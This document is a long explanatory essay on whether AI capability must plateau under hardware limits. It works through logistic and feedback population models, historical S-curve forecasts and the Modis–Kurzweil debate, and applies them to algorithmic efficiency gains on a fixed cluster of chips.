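# Resource limits on the growth of AI capability, and what gains in algorithmic efficiency do to them

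## The argument that growth must level off, and the efficiency reply

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, which need electricity. Developers have made the systems more capable partly by using more of both. Chips, power and money are finite, which raises the question of whether growth in AI capability must level off, and at what level. Many forecasts about AI depend heavily on the answer, because the forecasters assume that fast improvement will continue for years. Some expect it to continue because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI.

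In ecology's standard model of growth on a limited supply, a population with plenty of food grows by the same percentage in every period, which is exponential growth. As food becomes scarce, growth slows, and the population eventually levels off at the size the supply can support, called its carrying capacity or ceiling. Plotted over time, the population forms a stretched S, called the logistic curve or S-curve (writers on AI often say "sigmoid"). Some people argue that AI capability is on such a curve and that the supply of hardware sets its ceiling. Others reply that better software keeps getting more work out of the same hardware, which raises the ceiling.

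### The petri dish

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) gives one of the plainest versions of the argument. Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI to bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Then either their growth flattens into an S-curve or the population collapses. He argues that five things limit AI in the same way. First, Moore's law, the decades-long trend of fitting more transistors on a chip, is slowing. Second, he expects algorithms to stop improving much, as sorting algorithms did after large gains between 1956 and 1959. Third, training text is finite. Fourth, new knowledge needs experiments, which take time. Fifth, the world is too chaotic for even a far better reasoner to predict very far ahead. Hartmann concludes that AI will probably level off near the ability of an extremely intelligent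 person who holds all human knowledge in their head.

His argument depends largely on the logical point that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth, so anyone who expects exponential growth has to assume that no constraint will bind.

The same argument is older than current AI systems. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) directed it against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted runaway technological change by the middle of this century. Modis argues that natural growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, whether in rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics or sales of a new product, so anything that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. A forum essay, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, suggests that if an AI with 200 "points" of intelligence draws one kilowatt, a few more points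 might take ten times the power. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how expense could stall growth well before electricity ran out.

A writer on LessWrong has also described, without endorsing, a version of this argument with a reassuring conclusion about safety. If each further step in ability takes more resources than the last, the leading AI cannot stay far ahead of the others. The world then ends up with many systems of roughly equal power, none of which can simply take over, and which have to deal with one another and with people. The writer's main objection is that S-curves tend to come in series, with a new technology improving quickly as progress in the old one slows.

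### What a cluster of fixed size can do

According to the efficiency reply, even if the number of chips is fixed, they can do more work as algorithms improve. In the same way, better farming has let the same land feed more people.

Researchers count computation, or "compute", in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* expresses the compute used to train a model as the product of four quantities: the training time, the number of processor cores, the peak speed of each core in operations per second, and the utilisation rate. The utilisation rate is the share of peak speed that a program uses, so it cannot exceed 100%.

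A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a 100-day training run at 20% of peak speed. If nobody ever adds a chip, the cluster's physical compute, meaning the computation its chips can perform without counting software improvements, stays the same from year to year, but algorithmic efficiency can change. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles if a new method matches the old model with half the FLOP. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

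Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months. After t months, algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of 2^(t/8). After a year the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the cluster does the work of 2.8 clusters running last year's software, and the 100-day run takes 35 days. After two years the factor is 8, and after three it is about 23. The cluster's physical compute stays constant, but its effective compute grows exponentially for as long as the halvings continue.

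Two different kinds of software improvement get more out of the same chip, and how long these efficiency gains can continue depends on the kind.

One kind of gain makes the chip perform more operations per second. Much of a chip's arithmetic hardware sits idle while data travels to and from memory, and engineers can reduce this idle time by rewriting the low-level programs, called kernels. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises an argument by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on kernels, that leading training runs often reach only about 20% utilisation and that finished models answering users often run in the single digits. Together AI has a commercial interest in optimism here, since its kernels team works to recover unused performance. Even at face value, the figures imply a modest ceiling. Going from 20% to 100% is a fivefold gain, and if the eight-month doublings in the example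 came from this source alone, they would end after about 19 months. A program that starts at 5% has a factor of twenty to gain, which would last a little under three years. Fu also counts on training with less precise four-bit numbers, which raises the chip's peak speed and so adds some room beyond these limits.

Fu was answering Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that the physical reality of computation will prevent artificial general intelligence from arriving. According to the description of the two men's debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), his case is about memory movement and the "von Neumann bottleneck", the need to carry data back and forth between the memory and the processor. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. If slow memory is part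 of the reason why utilisation is low, then better kernels will recover only the part of the unused performance that is not lost to slow memory.

The other kind of gain, algorithmic efficiency proper, reduces the number of operations needed for a result. It doesn't measure how fast the chip performs those operations, so any change in utilisation has to be counted as a separate factor in the cluster's output. Unlike utilisation, algorithmic efficiency has no hard limit at 100%. Some minimum number of operations must exist, since, as Hartmann remarks, nobody will train a billion parameters with one subtraction, but no specification sheet gives it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the human brain as a rough marker. It estimates that large language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, counting the computation a brain has performed by adulthood,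 and that the true limit is probably well beyond the brain. A factor of 100,000 is nearly 17 doublings, or about eleven years at the pace in the example.

That comparison is looser than the utilisation figures. When readers questioned it, Hartmann suggested that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, so that a child starts with something closer to a finished model than a blank one. He still agreed that large efficiency gains must exist somewhere, and called his point about algorithms the weakest in the essay. One of those readers, Thomas Larsen, had explained why it is weak. The measured laws relating performance to compute and data describe a particular algorithm, so they cannot show that no better one exists.

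The effect of an efficiency gain also depends on which uses of the cluster it applies to. Training compute makes a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models. In a cluster of fixed size, the three compete for the same chips. A method that halves the compute needed for training may not change the compute needed to run the model, and a method that speeds up inference does not directly speed up training. "The cluster does the work of 2.8 clusters" is strictly true only if the gain applies to everything the cluster does.

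### Three claims in one slogan

The sentence "all exponentials become S-curves" conflates three claims: that a limit exists, that it is near, and that growth will slow smoothly as it approaches the limit.

Hardly anyone disputes that a limit exists. Modis reports that Kurzweil concedes it but says it is too far off to matter. Larsen told Hartmann that he too expects a sigmoid. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts enormous growth but accepts that a feedback loop in software must eventually plateau. This agreement settles little, because there are several limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the limits of intelligence itself, of intelligence per unit of resource, of a hardware paradigm such as silicon chips, and of an algorithmic paradigm such as neural networks. Growth might stop at one of the lower limits, far below what physics allows. For the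 fixed cluster, the relevant limit is what the best possible software could do on those 1,000 chips, and the best possible neural network may fall well short of that.

This also answers Hartmann's logical point. He is right that endless exponential growth requires that no constraint ever binds, but his opponents' argument requires only that the constraints not bind until AI is far above human ability.

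The disagreement is about whether the limit is near. Hartmann expects the constraints to bind at about the level of human knowledge, within an order of magnitude. Modis allowed roughly another factor of ten after an exponential trend starts to affect society seriously. Larsen expects the curve to level off far above human level. A commenter on *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a LessWrong post that urges forecasters to show the leveling off in their graphs, objects that a curve is of little use until someone says whether it approaches 1 or 10¹⁰⁰.

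*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the burden of proof on those who think growth in AI capability will soon level off. If they have a model of AI progress, it should include the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. If they don't, they are treating AI as a black box, and the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Dating the present era of AI from 2019 gives about seven more years. In the usual form of the rule, the chance that the trend survives another s years is 7/(7 + s), so the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

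The demand for a model seems fair. But the Lindy figure supports the efficiency reply less than it appears to, because the trend since 2019 came from a growing stock of chips as well as better software. Seven years of growth from both sources are weak evidence of how long better software could sustain growth alone, as it would have to on the fixed cluster.

Two further points bear on how near the limit is, and neither clearly favours one side. First, the essay recalls the airspeed record, which three or four successive generations of engine raised until it stuck at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Kurzweil's argument relies on such successions continuing. Modis answers that the succession itself follows a larger S-curve, and the airspeed record fits both views. Second, better software relieves only some of Hartmann's five constraints. He points out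 that unlimited compute applied to a small collection of handwritten digits would still produce a limited model. The Astral Codex Ten essay notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data, but admits that nobody knows how long that will continue.

The sources differ on whether growth would slow smoothly. Hartmann expects the last steps to take much longer than the first. *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, argues that packing in more transistors becomes steadily more expensive and difficult, so progress gets gradually harder rather than stopping abruptly. But Modis describes chaotic fluctuations as a growing quantity nears its ceiling, and the unlucky bacteria in Hartmann's own example die off. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks research progress usually looks like an exponential that runs into a brick wall.

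If growth always slowed gradually before reaching a limit, an unbroken exponential trend would suggest that the limit was still some way off. But if growth can stop abruptly, people who expect it to continue can't take reassurance from the trend, and sceptics can't count on seeing an early slowdown in the data.

To judge how near the limit is, we first write it as an equation with a ceiling that can move. We then ask whether a growth curve can reveal that ceiling, and measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Next, we ask whether these efficiency gains would continue if compute stopped growing, whether each gain helps research enough to produce the next, and whether research would run short of compute for experiments. Last, we estimate how much further software and hardware can improve, because those estimates depend on all the other steps.

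## Writing the limit as an equation with a ceiling that can move

In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published the equation that ecologists still use for growth towards a limit. Its modern form is

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

P is the size of the population, t is time, and dP/dt is the number of members added per unit of time. The constant r is the growth rate per member when food is plentiful, so an r of 0.02 a year means growth of 2% a year. K is the carrying capacity, and the term in brackets is the share of it that is unused. While P is tiny compared with K, that share is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially at the rate r. As P approaches K, the share falls to zero and growth stops.

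Suppose a colony of bacteria starts at size 1, doubles every hour when food is plentiful (which makes r about 0.69 per hour), and lives in a dish that can support a colony of size 100. Its size after each of the first ten hours is 2.0, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4, 72.1, 83.8 and 91.2. Without the ceiling, it would have reached 1,024. The colony adds the most in the seventh hour, when it passes half its ceiling, but growth per member falls throughout, from 98% in the first hour to 9% in the tenth.

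Verhulst wrote the equation differently, as dP/dt = rP − sP², where s measures how strongly crowding slows growth. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska, 2025) credits two later researchers, Pearl and Reed, with popularising the version with K, which equals r/s. According to *Feedback in Dynamical Systems*, Verhulst spoke of a natural long-run population level, not a carrying capacity. His version makes it easier to see that the ceiling is a ratio of two constants, not a stock of food, and that it moves if either constant changes.

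If K is fixed, every population that starts between zero and K ends at K. The argument that growth must level off therefore depends on K being constant, or at least never rising very far. That assumption is reasonable for an isolated population whose food supply renews at a steady rate. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska note that if the food supply doesn't renew, the plateau is short and a decline follows.

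K can also rise while the supply stays the same, if a gain in efficiency means each member needs less. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska give the example of mammoths that rising seas cut off on an island near the west coast of North America around 10,000 BCE. Their descendants shrank to as little as a tenth of the mainland animals' weight, so the same vegetation could support more of them.

A population can grow exponentially even while a limit is slowing its growth, provided the limit is also rising. Suppose that something outside the population doubles K every eight months, and that the population would double every two months if its supply were unlimited. The population then settles at 75% of K. With a quarter of K unused, it grows at a quarter of its unlimited rate, doubling every eight months, and it keeps growing with K for as long as K rises. Evidence that a resource is holding growth back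 therefore does not show that growth is about to stop.

### Growth that raises its own ceiling

In that example the ceiling rises for outside reasons. Human beings raise their own ceiling, since each new person is another mouth to feed but also another pair of hands, and sometimes an inventor. The mathematical ecologist Joel Cohen put this into two equations in *Population Growth and Earth's Human Carrying Capacity*, which *Science* published in 1995. Miller, in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*, a worksheet for mathematics students at the University of South Carolina, sets them out:

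dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c · dP/dt

The first equation is Verhulst's without the division by K, so r is now the growth rate per member for each unit of room left under the ceiling. In the second equation, the ceiling rises by c whenever the population grows by one. Cohen called c the Condorcet parameter, after the eighteenth-century thinker who trusted human ingenuity to solve the problems that population growth creates.

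A teaching page by DASIL, a data-analysis lab at Grinnell College, explains the values of c. If c is above 1, each extra person raises the ceiling by more than that person consumes, as might happen if doctors cure diseases better when more of them work together. If c is between 0 and 1, which the page describes as most realistic for human populations, each extra person raises the ceiling by less than that person consumes. If c is negative, each extra person lowers the ceiling.

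The behaviour of the model follows from the room under the ceiling, K − P. When the population grows by one, K rises by c and P rises by 1, so the room changes by c − 1. This gives three cases:

- If c is below 1, the room shrinks with every addition. It eventually reaches zero, and growth stops.
- If c equals 1, the room never changes. Growth per member is r times a constant, so the population grows exponentially forever.
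- If c is above 1, the room widens with every addition. Growth per member keeps rising, so the population grows faster than exponentially.

If a population starts at P = 1 with a ceiling of K = 2, the ceiling at any later time is 2 + c(P − 1). If the population levels off, it does so where P = K, which gives a final level of 1 + 1/(1 − c).

| c | Room left when P reaches 1.5 | Final level |
|---|---|---|
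| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | none (exponential growth) |
| 2 | 1.5 | none (faster than exponential) |

The formula adds up successive rounds of growth. The population first fills the one unit of room it started with, which raises the ceiling by c. Filling that new room raises the ceiling by a further c², and so on. For c = 0.5, the additions to the population are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which sum to 2. Adding the original population of 1 gives 3.

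The final level is very sensitive to c when c is close to 1. It is 11 for c = 0.9, 21 for c = 0.95 and 101 for c = 0.99. Someone who could measure c only to within a tenth might not be able to tell a modest ceiling from a huge one, or from no ceiling.

Any constant c below 1 also produces an ordinary logistic curve. With c = 0.9, substituting the formula for K into the first equation gives dP/dt = 0.1rP(11 − P), which is the equation for a population with a fixed ceiling of 11. The population curve alone would not show that the ceiling had started at 2. Cohen called the 11 a "virtual carrying capacity" and the 0.1r a "virtual Malthusian parameter", and Miller asks students to explain these terms.

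When c is above 1, the population becomes infinite in a finite time. With c = 2 and the same starting point, the room under the ceiling always equals P, so dP/dt = rP². The solution is P = 1/(1 − rt), which becomes infinite at time 1/r. If r is 0.1 a year, the population reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, 8 after eight years and nine months, and infinity after ten. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* describes the same outcome for models in which technological progress keeps the carrying capacity ahead of the population.

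This explosion depends on Cohen's leaving out the division by K. Miller points out that the omission makes no qualitative difference when K is fixed, but it does when K moves. In Verhulst's original version, growth per member can never exceed r, however much room there is. With c = 2 and the same start, the population is always at half its ceiling, so it grows exponentially at the rate r/2 and never reaches infinity. With c = 1, its growth approaches a constant amount per year. The two versions reach a plateau under the same conditions and at the same height. When there is no plateau, they differ in how fast the population grows, which depends on whether anything caps growth per member.

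### A value of c that falls

Holding c constant is a strong assumption, because the thousandth farmer on a piece of land probably adds less than the tenth. Cohen therefore considered a variant in which c = L/P, where L is a constant that he named after John Stuart Mill. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (Stutz, 2014) describes L as the population size beyond which another person no longer brings any economy of scale. In this variant, c is above 1 while P is below L and drops below 1 once P passes L.

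If the starting point is again P = 1 and K = 2, and L is 3, the ceiling becomes 2 + 3 ln P, where ln is the natural logarithm. The gap between the ceiling and the population is 1 at the start, 2.1 when the population reaches 2, and 2.3 when it reaches 3. Growth per member more than doubles over this stretch, so the population grows faster than exponentially. The gap then shrinks to 1.8 at a population of 5 and 0.8 at 7, and growth stops at about 8.4.

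The plateau doesn't depend on setting L = 3. For any L above the starting population, c begins above 1, so growth is faster than exponential at first. But the ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the population, and a growing quantity eventually overtakes any fixed multiple of its own logarithm, so the population must catch up with its ceiling. The same holds for any rule that makes c start above 1 and later stay below some fixed number less than 1. Since one curve can include both explosive growth and a final plateau, seeing one is not evidence against the other.

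### Two thousand years of human population

Human population is the best-documented case of a species that raises its own ceiling. Early forecasters modeled it as an ordinary logistic curve, which has a fixed ceiling. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, Pearl and others predicted one carrying capacity after another, and the population passed each one without leveling off.

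In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two fellow electrical engineers dropped the ceiling from the equation. They fitted two millennia of population estimates with a hyperbola, N = C/(t_s − t), where N is the number of people, C is a constant and t_s is the year in which the curve becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half the time that remains before t_s. The fit put t_s in 2026, and the title of their article named the day, Friday, 13 November. The fit was serious, but *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that the day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen's equations above also give a hyperbola when c = 2, and DeLong (2024) notes that such growth requires positive feedbacks strong enough to outweigh the negative ones.

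Yakovenko repeats the exercise with modern data and finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, with t_s at 2030. Before 1700, population also grew faster than exponentially, but on a much slower curve. The speed of growth roughly quadrupled around 1693, which he attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. On this account, the strength of the feedback changed when people found a large new source of energy.

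The sources disagree about when population growth stopped following the hyperbola. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure to 1960, while Yakovenko dates it to the years after 2000. Part of the difference comes from Yakovenko's graph, which plots 1/N and so compresses differences between large populations. His fitted curve already gives about 6.3 billion people for 1990, almost a fifth more than the actual number of about 5.3 billion.

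Von Foerster's own curve stayed accurate for longer. With his constants it gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, slightly fewer than the real number, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby could still publish an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For the start of 2023 the same formula gives about 47 billion, against about 8 billion in reality. On a hyperbola the growth rate per person must keep rising, but Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska find that it rose with population only until about 1968 and has fallen since. The population therefore stayed on or above the curve for at least two decades after its growth rate began to fall.

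### Why the ceiling rose, and why growth slowed

Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic model to explain their curve. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land, and that population grows until income per person falls to a subsistence level, so population is always at its ceiling. If land receives a third of output, which he calls a generous estimate, doubling the level of technology raises the number of people the land can support eightfold.

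His other main assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many people there are. Everyone can use an idea without having to invent it again, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves for everyone. Together, the two assumptions imply that more people produce more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so population again follows a hyperbola.

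Kremer tested this on estimates of world population that go back a million years. Growth averaged 0.06% a year in the first two centuries CE, when the population was 170 million. It was about 0.6% in the first half of the nineteenth century, when the population was 900 million, and 2.0% in the 1960s, when it was 3 billion. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

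The oldest figures rest on archaeology and are very rough, although Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it. Correlation over time also can't show that larger populations caused faster technological change, so he compares societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, had faster technological change, as the loop implies.

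The simple model predicts ever faster growth, so it can't explain why population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Kremer's fuller version can, because it limits how fast a population can grow. Stutz puts the natural maximum for humans between 1% and 10% a year. As the ceiling rose faster, population could no longer keep up with it, so income per person rose above subsistence. Richer people had more surviving children when incomes were low, but fewer when incomes were high, partly because their time had become more valuable. Population growth therefore slowed while the ceiling was still rising.

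Kremer therefore attributes the slowdown to higher income and falling fertility, and explicitly not to overpopulation or environmental collapse. Stutz likewise says only declining fertility has slowed global growth, and DASIL considers rising incomes a more likely cause than a carrying capacity. The population explosion ended because people used the gains from technology to live better instead of having more children, not because of famine.

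This creates a problem for Cohen's falling-c variant, which otherwise fits the record well. In his run L is 3.7 billion, and growth per person peaks when population reaches L. The real population was about 3.7 billion in 1970, close to when growth per person actually peaked. Stutz finds the match with historical estimates surprisingly close, and the variant clearly fits better than a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling. But the model wrongly attributes the slowdown to a lack of room, when growth actually slowed while there was still room to spare.

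The fit is also less impressive given its starting values. Miller starts with 252 million people and a ceiling only 789,000 higher. That gap widens by about 0.5% a year in the early centuries, so a starting gap ten times as large would bring the population explosion forward by roughly 450 years, and nobody can know the gap in the year 1 that precisely. The model's growth rate peaks at about 1% a year, around half the real peak. Solving the equations as written gives a final level of about 15.5 billion people, which deserves little confidence. Stutz adds that the ceiling in Cohen's variant can never fall, and he proposes an extra term for the damage done by consumption.

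Both sides of the dispute about AI can draw on this history. The human population grew about 750-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1960 on the same planet. The efficiency side can point out that the amount of land did not set the limit, and that everyone who calculated a ceiling from the methods of their time got it wrong. But the supply of resources grew too, because people settled new land and began to use fossil fuels. On Yakovenko's account, the fastest growth began with those fuels, so it came from a new resource at least as much as from better use of an old one. This makes the history weaker support for growth on a fixed cluster of chips than it first appears.

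The sceptics can point out that an explosive trend lasting centuries did end, and that the model behind it gave no date for the end because its equation left out the cause. But that growth stopped well below its ceiling, unlike the growth in Hartmann's petri dish. Anyone applying the lesson to AI would need to identify an equivalent of falling birth rates. One candidate is that AI companies might use efficiency gains to serve customers more cheaply instead of doing more research, as families used their gains to raise their incomes.

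### The same equations for a cluster of chips

*1960* (Alexander, 2019), an essay on von Foerster's prediction, connects the two subjects. In the old loop, technology led to more people, who produced more technology. The loop weakened when people began having fewer children. AI could restore it by turning money into researchers, without waiting for people to be born and grow up.

On a cluster that never gets another chip, money alone can't do this. The ceiling becomes

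K = chips × efficiency

where "chips" stands for the physical compute of the cluster and "efficiency" for algorithmic efficiency, so K is the cluster's effective compute. P is the amount of useful AI work that developers are actually getting out of the cluster, in the same units. It can lag behind K because they need time to turn a better method into a working system. With the chips fixed, K rises only when efficiency does.

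Efficiency can rise because human researchers find improvements or because the AI systems do. In the first case, the ceiling rises whatever the AI systems do, as in the example where K doubled every eight months. AI work then grows along with the ceiling, and slows when the researchers run out of improvements to find or of people to look for them. In the second case, there is a feedback loop, because better methods let the same chips do more AI research, which leads to better methods. Then c, the amount of new effective compute that results from each unit of extra AI work, is above zero.

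The worked cases carry over directly. With P at 1 and K at 2, a c of 0.5 takes the cluster to 1.5 times its original ceiling and a c of 0.9 takes it to 5.5 times, with no new hardware. A c above 1 gives accelerating growth on fixed chips, at least for a while. People who study AI progress usually count in doublings rather than units, and their counterpart of c is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (They also write it r, but it has nothing to do with Verhulst's r.)

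The acceleration can't last forever, because some best possible program for the cluster exists. Suppose that program is 500 times as efficient as today's software, so K can rise from 2 to at most 1,000. Suppose also that c is 2 until K reaches that limit and zero afterwards, and that r is 0.1 a year. AI work doubles in the first five years and again in the next two and a half. The last efficiency gain arrives shortly before the end of the tenth year, as AI work passes 500. Within about another month, AI work levels off at almost exactly 1,000.

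In this example, growth explodes and then plateaus, so Hartmann is right about the plateau and his opponents are right about the explosion. The growth also ends abruptly, like the research trends that seem to run into a brick wall. Growth per unit of work keeps rising until the improvements run out, and the curve before that point shows no sign of the ceiling. If c had fallen gradually, as in Cohen's variant, growth would have started to slow much earlier.

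The example uses Cohen's version of the equation, which puts no cap on the growth rate, so the timing shouldn't be taken literally. Human population growth had such a cap because children take years to raise. Copying a program is quick, but training runs and experiments take time. If they impose a similar cap, the climb would be slower for the same c and the same final ceiling.

Almost any growth path can eventually level off into an S-shape, so the useful disagreements are about the value of c, including how soon it falls below 1, and how high the ceiling is at that point.

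## Reading a ceiling off a growth curve

One way to find the ceiling is to fit a logistic curve to AI progress to date and read off the level at which the curve goes flat. This requires no theory of chips or algorithms, and no estimate of c or the best possible program. It works only once growth has slowed noticeably, because until then logistic curves with very different ceilings look nearly the same.

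Suppose two populations start at 1 and have the same growth rate of 1, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gap, as a share of the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 14% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 54% |

At time 2 the ceilings differ tenfold and the populations by 5%, which is less than the error in many real measurements.

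A logistic curve has three unknowns: its starting level, its growth rate and its ceiling. Three readings at equal intervals are enough to work out all of them. If the readings are y₀, y₁ and y₂, the ceiling is

K = y₁(2y₀y₂ − y₀y₁ − y₁y₂) / (y₀y₂ − y₁²)

In exactly exponential growth y₁² equals y₀y₂, so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. The denominator therefore depends on how far growth has fallen short of an exponential, which early on is a tiny amount. The population with a ceiling of 100 has sizes of 1, 4.33 and 16.87 at times 0, 1.5 and 3, and the formula correctly gives 100. If the middle reading is 5% too high, the formula gives 57, and if it is 5% too low, about 2,700. If it is 6% too low, growth seems to be faster than exponential and the formula no longer gives a ceiling. More readings help, because some of the errors cancel, but the estimate still depends on a small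 departure from an exponential.

Modis gives the real example of cumulative US oil production. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits the data about as well as a logistic curve. By 1951, the total had reached around 20% of the ceiling he later fitted.

### Two forecasts with known outcomes

The best-known attempt to read a ceiling off a growth curve is Pearl and Reed's *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (1920), which fitted a logistic curve to the census counts from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197.27 million people. The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910, so the formula above reproduces this ceiling. If the 1910 count had been 5% higher, the ceiling would have been about 17% higher, at 230 million.

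The forecasts were very good at first. The curve gave 107.4 million for 1920, when the census counted 105.7 million, and 122.4 million for 1930, when it counted 122.8 million. For 1940 the forecast was 3.7% too high. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) therefore fitted a new curve to all the counts up to that year, and the ceiling fell to 184 million. Both curves matched the 16 counts very well, and the three researchers declined to say which would better predict the 1950 count.

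Neither curve stayed accurate for long. Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data* lists 151 million people in 1950, already above both curves, and 203 million in 1970, above both ceilings. Thirty more years of data had moved the estimated ceiling in the wrong direction. A logistic curve fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a ceiling of 442.5 million.

Pearl and colleagues said their forecasts would hold only if nothing seriously altered the conditions of growth, and that if something did, they would calculate a new curve. That is reasonable for a demographer, but it makes the method much less useful in the dispute about AI, which is about whether better software will keep altering those conditions.

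The method has also had successes. In the 1980s some forecasters expected AIDS to kill a growing share of Americans for many years. Modis fitted a logistic curve to AIDS deaths as a share of all US deaths, using data up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3%, with growth almost complete by 1994. Later data followed it closely until 1995, before better drugs brought deaths down. An epidemic suits the method because infection spreads through a limited number of people at risk. But when Modis returned to the data ten years later, he found that the official figures he had used had changed by up to 80%, so it is hard to know how much of the agreement was luck.

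### How much of the curve a fit needs

Modis and Alain Debecker tried to measure how far such fits can go wrong. For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), they ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence.

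The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. He corrects for this by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the expected error.

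Pearl and Reed's fit roughly met the rule of thumb. The population in 1910 was 47% of the fitted ceiling, and the census was probably accurate to well within 10%. A 20% margin would have put the ceiling at 237 million at most, and the population passed that in the 1980s. The margin failed because it covers random scatter around a true logistic curve, but not a ceiling that moves or growth that was never logistic.

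The rule is also circular, because working out how much of the curve the data cover requires knowing the ceiling. In the three fits to the US census, the population was 47% of the way to its ceiling in 1910, 71% in 1940 and 64% in 2000.

Modis therefore wants a reason to expect a logistic curve before fitting one. Something should be multiplying and competing for a limited resource. Failing that, the data should already trace a large part of the S. The forecaster also has to choose what to plot. For Microsoft, Modis found that fitting quarterly revenue gave a dramatically different forecast from fitting total revenue since the company's founding.

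### One S-curve or a series of them

Modis's best-known use of logistic curves is his case against Kurzweil's singularity. The case rests on calculating how much an exponential trend can still grow once it begins to matter. When a logistic curve reaches a share p of its ceiling, the exponential it resembled at the start is 1/(1 − p) times as high. At 13% of the ceiling the exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two by then. He also argues that growth can't seriously affect society until it has covered about a tenth of its course. In his examples, the trend begins to matter at 7% to 13% of the ceiling, so it can still grow by a factor of 7 to 14.

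The weakness is that he needs the ceilings to calculate these percentages. For transistons on a microprocessor, he made the curve level off by the late 2020s before drawing any results from it. For world population, his two fits give very different ceilings. Data since 1900 give a curve that flattens out this century, while data since the year 0 give a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, nearly 300 times the population in 2000. He attaches an uncertainty of up to 75% to the larger figure, which is far too small to account for the difference.

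Some of his other ceilings have since proved too low. He wrote in 2012 that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. More than nine in ten people in both places now use it.

Kurzweil's reply relies on one technology taking over from another, as one type of engine replaced another while the airspeed record was rising. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives the example of shrinking transistors. In an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he described the overall trend as a cascade of S-curves, one for each technology.

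In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil also gives a reason to doubt that we can infer anything about the ceiling from when growth begins to matter. The early internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers almost unnoticed. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million and changed society, but on a logarithmic graph the curve had the same shape both times.

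Modis and Kurzweil predict different things about a series of S-curves. Modis expects a lull between one curve and the next, about as long as the period of fast growth before it. He also expects the series itself to follow a larger S-curve, and in the second half of that curve each new technology should add less than the one before and complete its own S-curve sooner. In Kurzweil's view, the gains need not shrink, and the lulls should be too short to change the overall trend. The size of each gain is better evidence than how quickly technologies replace one another, because faster turnover could mean either exhaustion or acceleration.

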